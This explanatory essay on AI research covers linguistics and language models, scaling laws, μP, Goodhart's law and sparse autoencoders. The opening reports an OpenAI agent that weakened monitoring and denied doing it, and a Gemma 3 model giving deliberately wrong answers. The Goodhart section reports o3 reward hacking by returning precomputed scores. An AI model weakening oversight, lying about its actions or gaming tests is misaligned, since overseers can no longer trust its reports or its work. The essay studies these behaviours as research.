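The rest of a reply sometimes shows why a model gave a wrong answer. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user asks for a single letter and says that a correct answer will help them build a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes it unlikely that the wrong letter was meant to fool the user. It was probably an attempt to refuse while still following the format instruction.

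Beliefs and desires are harder to establish for a model than for an animal. An observer can work out what an animal believes from what it does, because its main drives, such as hunger and fear, are well known. A model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and changing the prompt may alter either. In an ordinary conversation, an observer can also compare a model's statements only with its other statements. Models that use software provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

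Written reasoning also helps, within the limits that the experiments with hints revealed. Current models struggle to carry out complex deceptions without writing down their plans, but this may change as they become able to do more without writing.

An OpenAI agent has already met one of these conditions by denying something it had done. To decide whether it meant to deceive, researchers would need to repeat the episode with details changed. They could test whether the agent still weakens monitoring when this does not help with its task, or when its instructions clearly forbid it. They could also test whether it admits what it did to someone who obviously knows, and whether it still denies the action when the truth would have no consequences. An agent that had lost track of what it did would give much the same denial each time, while one that meant to deceive would deny it mainly when it could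 expect the lie to succeed.

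## Linguistics: the expectation that text alone could not teach grammar

Nearly all of a chatbot's sentences are grammatical, even though nobody gave the language model grammar rules to follow and pretraining only rewards it for predicting the next token. Many linguists expected that this would not be enough to learn grammar, mainly because of an argument about how children learn to speak.

### The poverty of the stimulus

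English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "can", to the front. "The baker will sing" becomes "Will the baker sing?" A learner who has heard only short examples could explain them with any of the three rules below, but two of the rules fail on longer sentences.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the last auxiliary | Move the auxiliary of the main clause |
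|---|---|---|---|
| The baker will sing | Right | Right | Right |
| The baker who can dance will sing | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The baker will hire someone who can dance | Right | Wrong | Right |

Moving the first auxiliary in the second statement gives "Can the baker who dance will sing?" The rule that always works depends on how words group into phrases and clauses, so linguists call it hierarchical. The other two rules are linear because they depend only on word order.

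A child could reject the rule "move the first auxiliary" after hearing a question such as "Will the baker who can dance sing?" But Legate and Yang estimated in 2002 that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Adults also rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. Yet most children of about five get these questions right.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in five steps, which apply to the question rule like this:

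1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. The sentences a child hears are limited and sometimes misleading, and they fit many of the wrong rules too.
3. Children reliably find the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do so from the same sentences.
5. Children must therefore have an innate bias, specific to language, that guides them to the right rule.

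Noam Chomsky made this argument famous, and he called the innate part universal grammar.

The second step is open to dispute. If a child has heard ten million words in five-word sentences, that is two million sentences, and 0.1% of them is 2,000, so the examples are rare but not absent. Other sentences may also provide indirect evidence, for instance by showing that "the baker who can dance" behaves as a unit.

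The poverty of the stimulus argument is about children, and it depends on how little language they hear. It applies to a machine only if the machine has no bias towards grammar and learns from a similar amount of language. By common estimates, a child has heard 10 to 50 million words by the age of three to five. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 200,000 times the upper figure, and the argument is no reason to think that a learner with that much text would fail to learn grammar.

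### The 1957 argument about word sequences

Linguists had another reason to doubt statistical learning. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it makes no sense, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. The statistical models of the time, called Markov or n-gram models, estimated the probability of a word by counting how often it had followed the previous few words. If a text contains neither "colorless green" nor "furiously sleep", counting gives both sentences the same probability, zero. Such a model also cannot learn the question rule in general, because the clause between the two auxiliaries can be longer than the few words the model uses.

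This argument shaped early language technology. Claude Shannon had already used statistics to predict the next letter of English text, but in the 1960s and 1970s researchers influenced by Chomsky turned to writing grammar rules by hand (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). One of the resulting programs, LUNAR, answered questions about moon rocks. The rules took a lot of work to write and often failed when people phrased things in unexpected ways.

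Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that many linguists still apply Chomsky's 1957 argument to models it does not fit. They call this mistake the "String Statistics Strawman". The linguists who make it reason that language is a system of structures, that language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words, and that Chomsky showed such statistics to be insufficient, so language models cannot model language.

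The conclusion does not follow, because the material a system learns from does not limit what it can represent. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learn language from sound, yet know more than patterns of sound. The 1957 argument relied on a model that counts particular word sequences. Even a model that only sorted words into parts of speech could give Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than its reverse, since English often puts two adjectives before a noun and seldom puts two after it. A transformer can go further, because it represents words with similar uses in similar ways and can connect words that are far apart. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular transformer has learned hierarchical rules.

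### The predictions of 2023

The best documented case of the expectation is an essay in the *New York Times* by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. Roberts is also a linguist, and Watumull was a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. They made several predictions about programs such as ChatGPT:

- The programs may well misunderstand "John is too stubborn to talk to". By analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something, they might take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone. It actually means that nobody can reason with him.
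- They cannot explain the rules of English syntax, and the correct explanations "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".
- They learn languages that no human could learn just as easily as human ones.
- Their predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".

On the day the essay appeared, a reader tested the first prediction by asking ChatGPT what the sentence about John meant. In the MetaFilter discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), the reader reported that ChatGPT correctly took it to mean that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. A single prompt cannot show how often ChatGPT got such sentences wrong, and the essay had said only that it "may well" do so. But the essay mentions no attempt to ask ChatGPT about John, though it quotes a long exchange with it about the ethics of making Mars habitable.

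Results on syntax were mixed at first. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. One of their prompts asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer themselves. When they tried the prompt on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it could change if the verb did not take its subject and object the way "please" does. This is again a single prompt, but in *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) cites a larger experiment in which GPT-4's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched textbook English better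 than people's did.

The claim that grammar cannot be learned from data has therefore failed as a prediction about large models. Chomsky and his co-authors could reply that their deeper complaint was that a system could predict language well without explaining anything. A grammar test cannot settle that question. These results are also weak evidence for or against the poverty of the stimulus, because GPT-4 and Claude learned from far more words than any child hears.

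### Training on a child's share of words

Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test, called PoSH-Bench (Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis Benchmark). They trained small transformers from scratch on 10, 30 or 50 million words, which matches the estimates for children aged three to five. About three-quarters of this text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and speech to children, and the rest was simple writing. They removed every sentence that they classed as direct evidence for the rules under test. They also trained models on 100 million words, which they left unfiltered because that is more language than a young child hears.

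Each test is a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The benchmark covers nine constructions, grouped into four phenomena, with 500 pairs for each construction.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
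| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Islands are phrases that a question word cannot move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". Binding rules determine which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. "Want to" can usually shrink to "wanna", but not in a question about who will do something, such as "Who do you want to laugh?"

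The next table shows the transformers' accuracy. The last column is for the original GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that has a similar design but learned from 40 gigabytes of mostly written text.

| Phenomenon | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words, unfiltered | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
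| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

GPT-2 scored poorly on "wanna", probably because the word rarely appears in writing. GPT-5.4, a much larger and more recent model, scored above 90% on all nine constructions.

Yang and colleagues stress that the transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after training on only 10 million words without direct evidence. But some of those scores may have little to do with grammar. The researchers also trained a word-sequence model of the 1957 kind, which looks back at only four words. With the same 10 million words, it scored 60.7% on question formation and 77.4% on "wanna", so the transformer had no real advantage on either. Islands and binding are better evidence that the transformer learned grammar. With 50 million words, it scored 72.2% on islands and 65.1% on binding, while the word-sequence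 model scored 61.4% and 43.1%.

Question formation, the example linguists have used most often to illustrate the argument, is thus the one these transformers failed to learn. Their accuracy stayed close to chance and did not improve with more data. Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate hardly helped, since accuracy with 50 million words was then 54.1%. A shortage of the crucial questions was evidently not the only reason the models failed.

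Children improve much faster than the models. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues compiled, children's accuracy on question formation rose from 38% among those aged about three to four and a half to 80% among those aged up to six. Their accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at six. The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models', but none of the models trained on up to 100 million words showed a similar improvement on question formation.

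### How the training objective changes the rule

Earlier experiments had also suggested that networks learn the wrong rule for forming questions. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a linear rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different objective, and their networks learned the hierarchical rule.

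The two experiments differed in what the loss measured. In the first, the networks had to convert a given statement into a question, while in the second they had to predict the text word by word, as language models do. Futrell and Mahowald consider word prediction the more realistic task and think that it let the networks use indirect evidence. One plausible reason is that tracking which words belong together helps a network predict every word, and the network can then use those groupings when it forms a question.

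This weakens the fourth step of the argument, which relied on it being hard to imagine how a general learner could find the right rule. It also shows that drawing conclusions about networks in general from one training task is risky. But Yang and colleagues point out that most successes of this kind used artificial data. Their own models also predicted text word by word, and on realistic language they still did poorly on question formation.

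### Languages that no human could learn

The essay's prediction about impossible languages seems to contradict the idea that machines cannot learn grammar, because the complaint is that language models learn too well (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If people have a universal grammar, they should find it hard to learn a language that violates it. A machine that learned such a language as easily as English would lack this human bias, so Chomsky and his co-authors concluded that it could tell us little about human language.

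Counting rules are the standard example. Some languages attach a word to the end of a phrase, but linguists know of none that places one exactly four words after the verb. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) report in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the essay supported its claim by linking to their 2020 study. That study tested recurrent networks, not transformers, on unnatural versions of real languages, such as ones with partly reversed sentences, and found that the networks learned them easily.

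In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) systematically altered a collection of English text. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each altered version and on matching versions of ordinary English. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a typical probability of 7% has a perplexity of about 14. The models learned English more efficiently than the altered languages, and random shuffles of the words were the hardest to learn.

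*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test with larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its English counterpart. The examples are altered versions of "He cleans his very messy bookshelf".

| Alteration | Example | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
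| New random order for every sentence | His bookshelf he messy cleans very | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
| Same scrambled order for all sentences of one length | Very he bookshelf his messy cleans | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | +30.3% | +15.0% | +10.1% |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |
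| Order reversed after a random point | He cleans bookshelf messy very his | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Whole sentence reversed | Bookshelf messy very his cleans he | +1.1% | −0.5% | Not reported |

The claim of "equal facility" is clearly wrong for GPT-2, at least for the shuffled languages. But a fully reversed language was barely harder than English, and larger models nearly closed some of the other gaps.

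### Disputes over the comparisons

Bowers and Mitchell object that the hardest languages are hard for reasons unrelated to universal grammar. Six different words can appear in 720 orders, and if the order is random, no learner can predict it. A language with a separate scrambled order for each sentence length is in effect many languages. They give more weight to the finding that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

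Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a different problem. In the counting language, a marker for the verb ending appears four words after the verb, while in the English version used for comparison it comes directly after the verb. The two versions therefore differ in distance as well as in the kind of rule, and a marker further away is harder to predict whatever the rule. Hunter proposed a comparison in which both markers can be some distance from the verb:

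- With a counting rule, the marker S comes four words after the verb, as in "He clean it with a big S red broom".
- With a phrase-based rule, it comes after the verb's object, as in "He clean it S with a big red broom" and "He clean the bookshelf that is messy S".

Human languages have many rules of the second kind and none of the first, so a model with human-like biases should learn the second kind more easily. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) treats it as an open question which language models, if any, would do so.

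The findings also depend on which languages researchers choose. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 models on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but reversing whole sentences made only two harder. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages, so perplexity did not separate possible languages from impossible ones. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) mentions another study in which GPT-2 had a lower perplexity on an impossible version of Italian than on real Italian.

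Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used other training settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ziv and colleagues argue that a sound method should give similar results despite such changes. Counting how many comparisons favour each side also treats tiny differences the same as large ones, and many of Ziv and colleagues' pairs of learning curves were almost identical.

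Much of the evidence fits a simpler explanation based on information locality, the tendency in human languages for words that help predict each other to be close together. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites research that identifies information locality as the main reason models find some artificial languages harder than others. Scrambling a sentence moves related words apart, whereas reversing it leaves the distance between every pair of words unchanged. This would explain why GPT-2 struggles with scrambled sentences but manages reversed ones, as the table shows. Such a model does have a bias that suits human language, but it concerns the distance between related words, not necessarily hierarchical structure.

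One result does not fit. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found reversed English much harder than ordinary English for GPT-2, with a loss up to 2.25 times as high. They trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence. Their recurrent networks showed little difference between the languages, as Mitchell and Bowers had found in 2020. The essay may have generalised from a type of network with weaker preferences than the transformers behind ChatGPT.

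Jia and colleagues see their results for larger models as closer to Chomsky's position, because the gap between possible and impossible languages shrank as models grew. However, they fine-tuned those larger models, which had already learned English in pretraining. A model that knows English can treat a reversed sentence as encoded English. Researchers would have to train larger models from scratch to find out whether they also learn impossible languages more easily without already knowing English.

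It is also unclear how strictly the human limit applies. Futrell and Mahowald point out that in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. Hunter answers that adults may solve such tasks as puzzles, using different mental abilities from those children use to acquire language. Children seem to have stronger preferences than models. *A promise of LLMs* cites experiments in which children who were taught a language with unnatural patterns changed it until it resembled human languages.

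Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, now think it is more useful to ask which impossible languages are hard for models to learn, and why, than to ask whether models can learn them. This is a sensible retreat from the claims on both sides, since the results support neither "equal facility" nor a consistent human-like preference.

### What linguists got right

Linguists were right that learning grammar from little evidence is a hard problem. Ordinary networks need far more language than children do, and they learn faster if they start with a suitable inductive bias. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes an experiment on how languages build syllables. The researchers first trained a network on many artificial languages that all followed one linguistic theory. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while standard networks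 needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with much more data.

The same approach has been less successful with grammar as a whole. According to Bowers and Mitchell, a later attempt to give a language model such a bias did not make it learn much more efficiently. Yang and colleagues tried three other methods: practice on nested brackets, guidance from sentence diagrams, and a short memory that grew during training. These improved scores on general grammar tests but gave no consistent benefit on PoSH-Bench. Nobody has yet built a bias into a network that makes it learn grammar as efficiently as a child, though linguists may be right that children have a helpful one.

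Rare structures are also still difficult, at least for the models linguists have studied most closely. For example, a question word normally cannot move out of a phrase like "without reading it", but "Which report did you file without reading?" is grammatical because "file" is also missing its object. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues in which language models were not sensitive to such exceptions. Models also have trouble with some sentences that mislead human readers, such as "After the guests ate the cake was cleared away". *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that most models found such sentences harder than other complicated structures, and that extra reasoning often did not help.

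The minimal pair, a standard tool of linguistics, has become one of the best ways to find such gaps. The probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical, because long sentences and rare words also lower the probability. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of these influences and so addresses the problem Chomsky raised in 1957. It also avoids asking a model to explain its grammar, which many fluent speakers cannot do either. The method still needs a control, since the simple word-sequence model passed three-quarters of the "wanna" pairs with no knowledge of phrases.

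### What a network can reveal about children

A network that learned a rule from what a child hears, without direct evidence for it or any built-in grammar, would show that innate grammar is not necessary for learning that rule. The results for islands and binding are a partial example, and would be stronger if the models had reached the accuracy of a six-year-old.

Even if a network learned grammar perfectly from text alone, that would not show that children learn it the same way. Different methods can achieve the same result, as when dolphins find prey by echoes and sharks find it by electric fields. A transformer is also not a blank slate, because its design and training favour some rules over others. McCoy adds that a successful network may have acquired the kind of formal structure that Chomsky's followers propose, which would partly support their view.

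A model's failure is just as hard to interpret. When the small transformers failed to learn question formation, innate grammar was only one possible explanation for why children succeed. Children also hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak. It is uncertain whether any of these explains the difference. For example, blind children learn language, so sight cannot be essential.

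GPT-5.4's high scores show that a general-purpose network can learn these rules, which many people doubted. They are not evidence about how much a child could learn from a child's experience. Unlike a young child, GPT-5.4 has probably also been trained on linguistics papers that contain these kinds of sentences and mark the ungrammatical ones with an asterisk.

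## Imported intuitions that held up

Minimal pairs from linguistics and the principle of least privilege from software security work on neural networks with little change. Ideas from physics, the mathematics of very large systems, economics and the neuroscience of vision now shape how developers choose a model's size, tune its settings, reward its answers and look inside it.

### Power laws from physics

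In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For example, the time a pendulum takes to swing is proportional to the square root of its length, so making a pendulum four times as long doubles its swing time, whatever its original length. Such a law lets physicists use measurements on small systems to predict how large ones behave, provided that no new effects become important between the two sizes.

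In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues reported that the loss of language models follows a power law in the number of parameters, over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to the results:

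loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other two terms are the additional loss from limited model size and limited data.

The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found constants that fit them much better. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed, and rounding had made the printed formula worse still. The corrected version is

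loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 22%, however large the model already is. The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same amount of compute to train.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
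|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. This was typical of models at the time. Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged it by advising developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

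The first scaling law misled developers for about two years, although it rested on careful measurements. Most of the models behind it were small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also lowered the step size on the same schedule in every run, so models trained on less data performed worse than they could have. Later work changed the exponents but kept the power law.

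The later error in the constants did less harm. For Gopher's computing budget, the original constants give an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters, and the corrected ones give about 72 billion. By the corrected formula, the smaller model's loss would be only about 0.003 above the best possible, because loss changes little near the optimum. The gap between the two recommendations widens as budgets grow. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original constants imply roughly 70 training tokens per parameter and the corrected ones roughly 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla's developers used.

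### Why predictable loss does not mean predictable abilities

The formula predicts a difference of 0.026 between the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 13.9%. Nobody could have worked out from this figure that the MMLU score would rise by 7.6 points. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher in four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and its unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's. People who forecast abilities directly did not do well either. A panel of 73 skilled forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022.

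One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, while an ability may depend on a few tokens that all have to be right. Suppose solving a certain kind of problem takes 20 correct tokens in a row, and a larger model raises the probability of each from 80% to 95%. The share of problems it solves then rises from about 1% to 36%. If such tokens make up one in 1,000 of the training text, the average loss falls by less than 0.0002. Even a perfect prediction of the loss from a scaling law could therefore fail to show that the model was about to acquire this ability.

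### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Before training starts, developers choose settings such as the step size and the typical size of the initial weights. They can try hundreds of combinations on a small model, but a very large model may be too expensive to train more than once.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a way to copy training settings from a small network to a large one, based on how sums of many random numbers behave. If n random numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum is typically about √n in size. Divided by √n, the sum has almost the same distribution for any large n. Someone who finds the best setting for the scaled sum of 256 numbers can therefore reuse it for 4,096.

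In a network, the matching quantity is the width, the number of units in a layer. A unit adds up one product for each of its inputs. At the start of training the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the width. But a training step changes all the weights in whichever directions move the unit's output the desired way. These changes don't cancel, and their combined effect grows in proportion to the width. (The same arithmetic explains why aligned changes to the pixels of an image can fool a classifier when random ones can't.)

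Suppose every input has size 1 and each step changes each weight by 0.001. With 256 inputs, one step moves the unit's output by 0.256. With 4,096 inputs, it moves the output by 4.096, which may be enough to ruin training. Dividing the step size by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the movement back to 0.256.

Yang and colleagues' full set of rules goes by the name of maximal update parametrization, or μP. For a network trained with Adam, making it 16 times wider calls for these changes:

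- The weights that receive the network's input keep their step size.
- All later weights get a step size 16 times smaller.
- The output weights also start 16 times smaller, whereas the usual practice would make them only four times smaller.

An ordinary network uses the same step size for every layer, but if the network is very wide, no single value suits them all. If the step size is small enough to keep the output stable, the input layer learns very little.

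When Yang and colleagues widened an ordinary image network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best step size changed by roughly a factor of ten. It stayed about the same when they used μP, a set of rules for adjusting training settings to a network's width. They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison was flawed because the second model handled word positions differently by mistake and used less precise arithmetic. A smaller translation experiment gives better evidence. Training diverged when settings were copied without the rules. Copying them with μP gave slightly better translations than tuning the full-sized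 model directly with the same amount of computation.

Developers have since adopted the method widely. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models trained with variants of it. Configuration files for Grok-2 and a technique called MetaP in Llama 4 suggest that commercial developers also use something similar.

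However, Kosson and colleagues found that the usual explanation for μP's success is mostly wrong. The theory assumes that weight changes stay aligned with a layer's inputs the way they are at the start of training. In language models this was true only briefly, and for the rest of training wide layers no longer needed smaller changes, relative to their weights, than narrow ones. Instead, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept learning similar across layers of different widths. In the variant that works well with μP, the shrinking does not slow down when the step size falls, and this eventually cancels μP's adjustment. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could get most of its benefit by raising the step size more gradually at the beginning.

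Copying settings from a small model to a large one also has limits, which the theory's inventors acknowledged. Settings that control overfitting do not transfer well, since the right amount of regularisation depends on both the amount of data and the size of the model. Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent*, report that the best step size changes sharply as a growing model passes the double descent peak, so the best step size for a small model on one side of the peak is a poor guide to the best one for a large model on the other. Mlodozeniec (2026), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer Across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, eases other limits by extending the method to networks with more layers, to longer training, and to separate settings for each layer.

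### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a hospital that has to shorten the wait between registration and treatment can leave patients in ambulances and register them later.

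In economics, Goodhart's law depends on people changing their behaviour because they know they are being judged. It applies to neural networks without any such awareness, because training strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that raises the score without serving the purpose behind it.

Chatbots offer a direct test. People can't judge every response during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens if this goes too far. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its preferences within 100,000 pairs of responses to train and check smaller reward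 models, the proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's parameters. Both move the responses away from what the model would originally have written, and d is the square root of a standard measure of that distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score followed these curves:

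best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the damage catches up. For best-of-n sampling, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The table shows the curve for invented values, with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
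| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's own score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think 60,000 responses were best.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. A larger language model did not make the problem noticeably worse, though they compared only two sizes.

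The gold score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual responses. Random error would only make the gains smaller. If the proxy is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 better, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Systematic error can arise if, for example, longer answers were usually better in the comparisons people judged. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and keep doing so after the answers have become far too long.

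The experiment's main weakness is its artificial judge. People choose responses that only look right, and the gold model's preferences may differ from theirs in other ways. But the pattern does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports similar deterioration for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences.

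Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the measure. By 2025 models were doing this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring software had already computed and returned it. METR found cheating in 30.4% of o3's runs on a set of research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, compared with 0.7% on a broader set where it usually could not. As the experiments with hints showed, a model's written reasoning may not reveal such behaviour. Goodhart's law gives developers good reason to expect cheating, but nobody has a curve that predicts when it will start or what form it will take.

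### From edge detectors to sparse autoencoders

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed a reason in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They had a computer learn a set of patterns from natural images, so that it could rebuild any small image patch by adding up a few of them. The computer was not programmed to look for edges, but the patterns it learned were mostly edges and bars like those the cells respond to. The requirement to use only a few patterns for each patch mattered, since principal components, a standard way of summarising data without this requirement, do not produce a full set of such patterns, as Olshausen and Field (1996) point out in a companion paper.

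This suggests that edge detectors come from the structure of images and not from anything peculiar to brains. If so, networks that learn from photographs should have them too, and they do. Most of the first-layer filters that Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012 from the image network AlexNet were edges at various angles or patches of colour.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) also considered codes with more patterns than the data have dimensions. In superposition, a language model's layer likewise represents more features than it has dimensions. If only a few features are active at once, the method that found edges in images might also find the features in a layer's activity. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find them in five steps.

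1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save one layer's activity at each token, for example as a list of 1,000 numbers.
2. An encoder, which works like an ordinary layer, turns each list into a much longer one, perhaps 16,000 feature strengths.
3. A decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds them up, to rebuild the original 1,000 numbers.
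4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. (Some versions instead limit how many features can be active.)
5. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is strongest, guess what it represents, and check the guess by strengthening or weakening it while the language model runs.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the activity is (3, 3) and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two features at strength 3 each rebuild the activity perfectly, and so does the third alone at strength 4.24. The total strength is 6 with the first two features and 4.24 with the third, so the penalty favours the explanation with a single feature.

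In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening that feature made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists more practical successes by other groups, such as finding and removing bias in a classifier and keeping a model from writing a certain kind of code when there were few labelled examples. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" with the same method.

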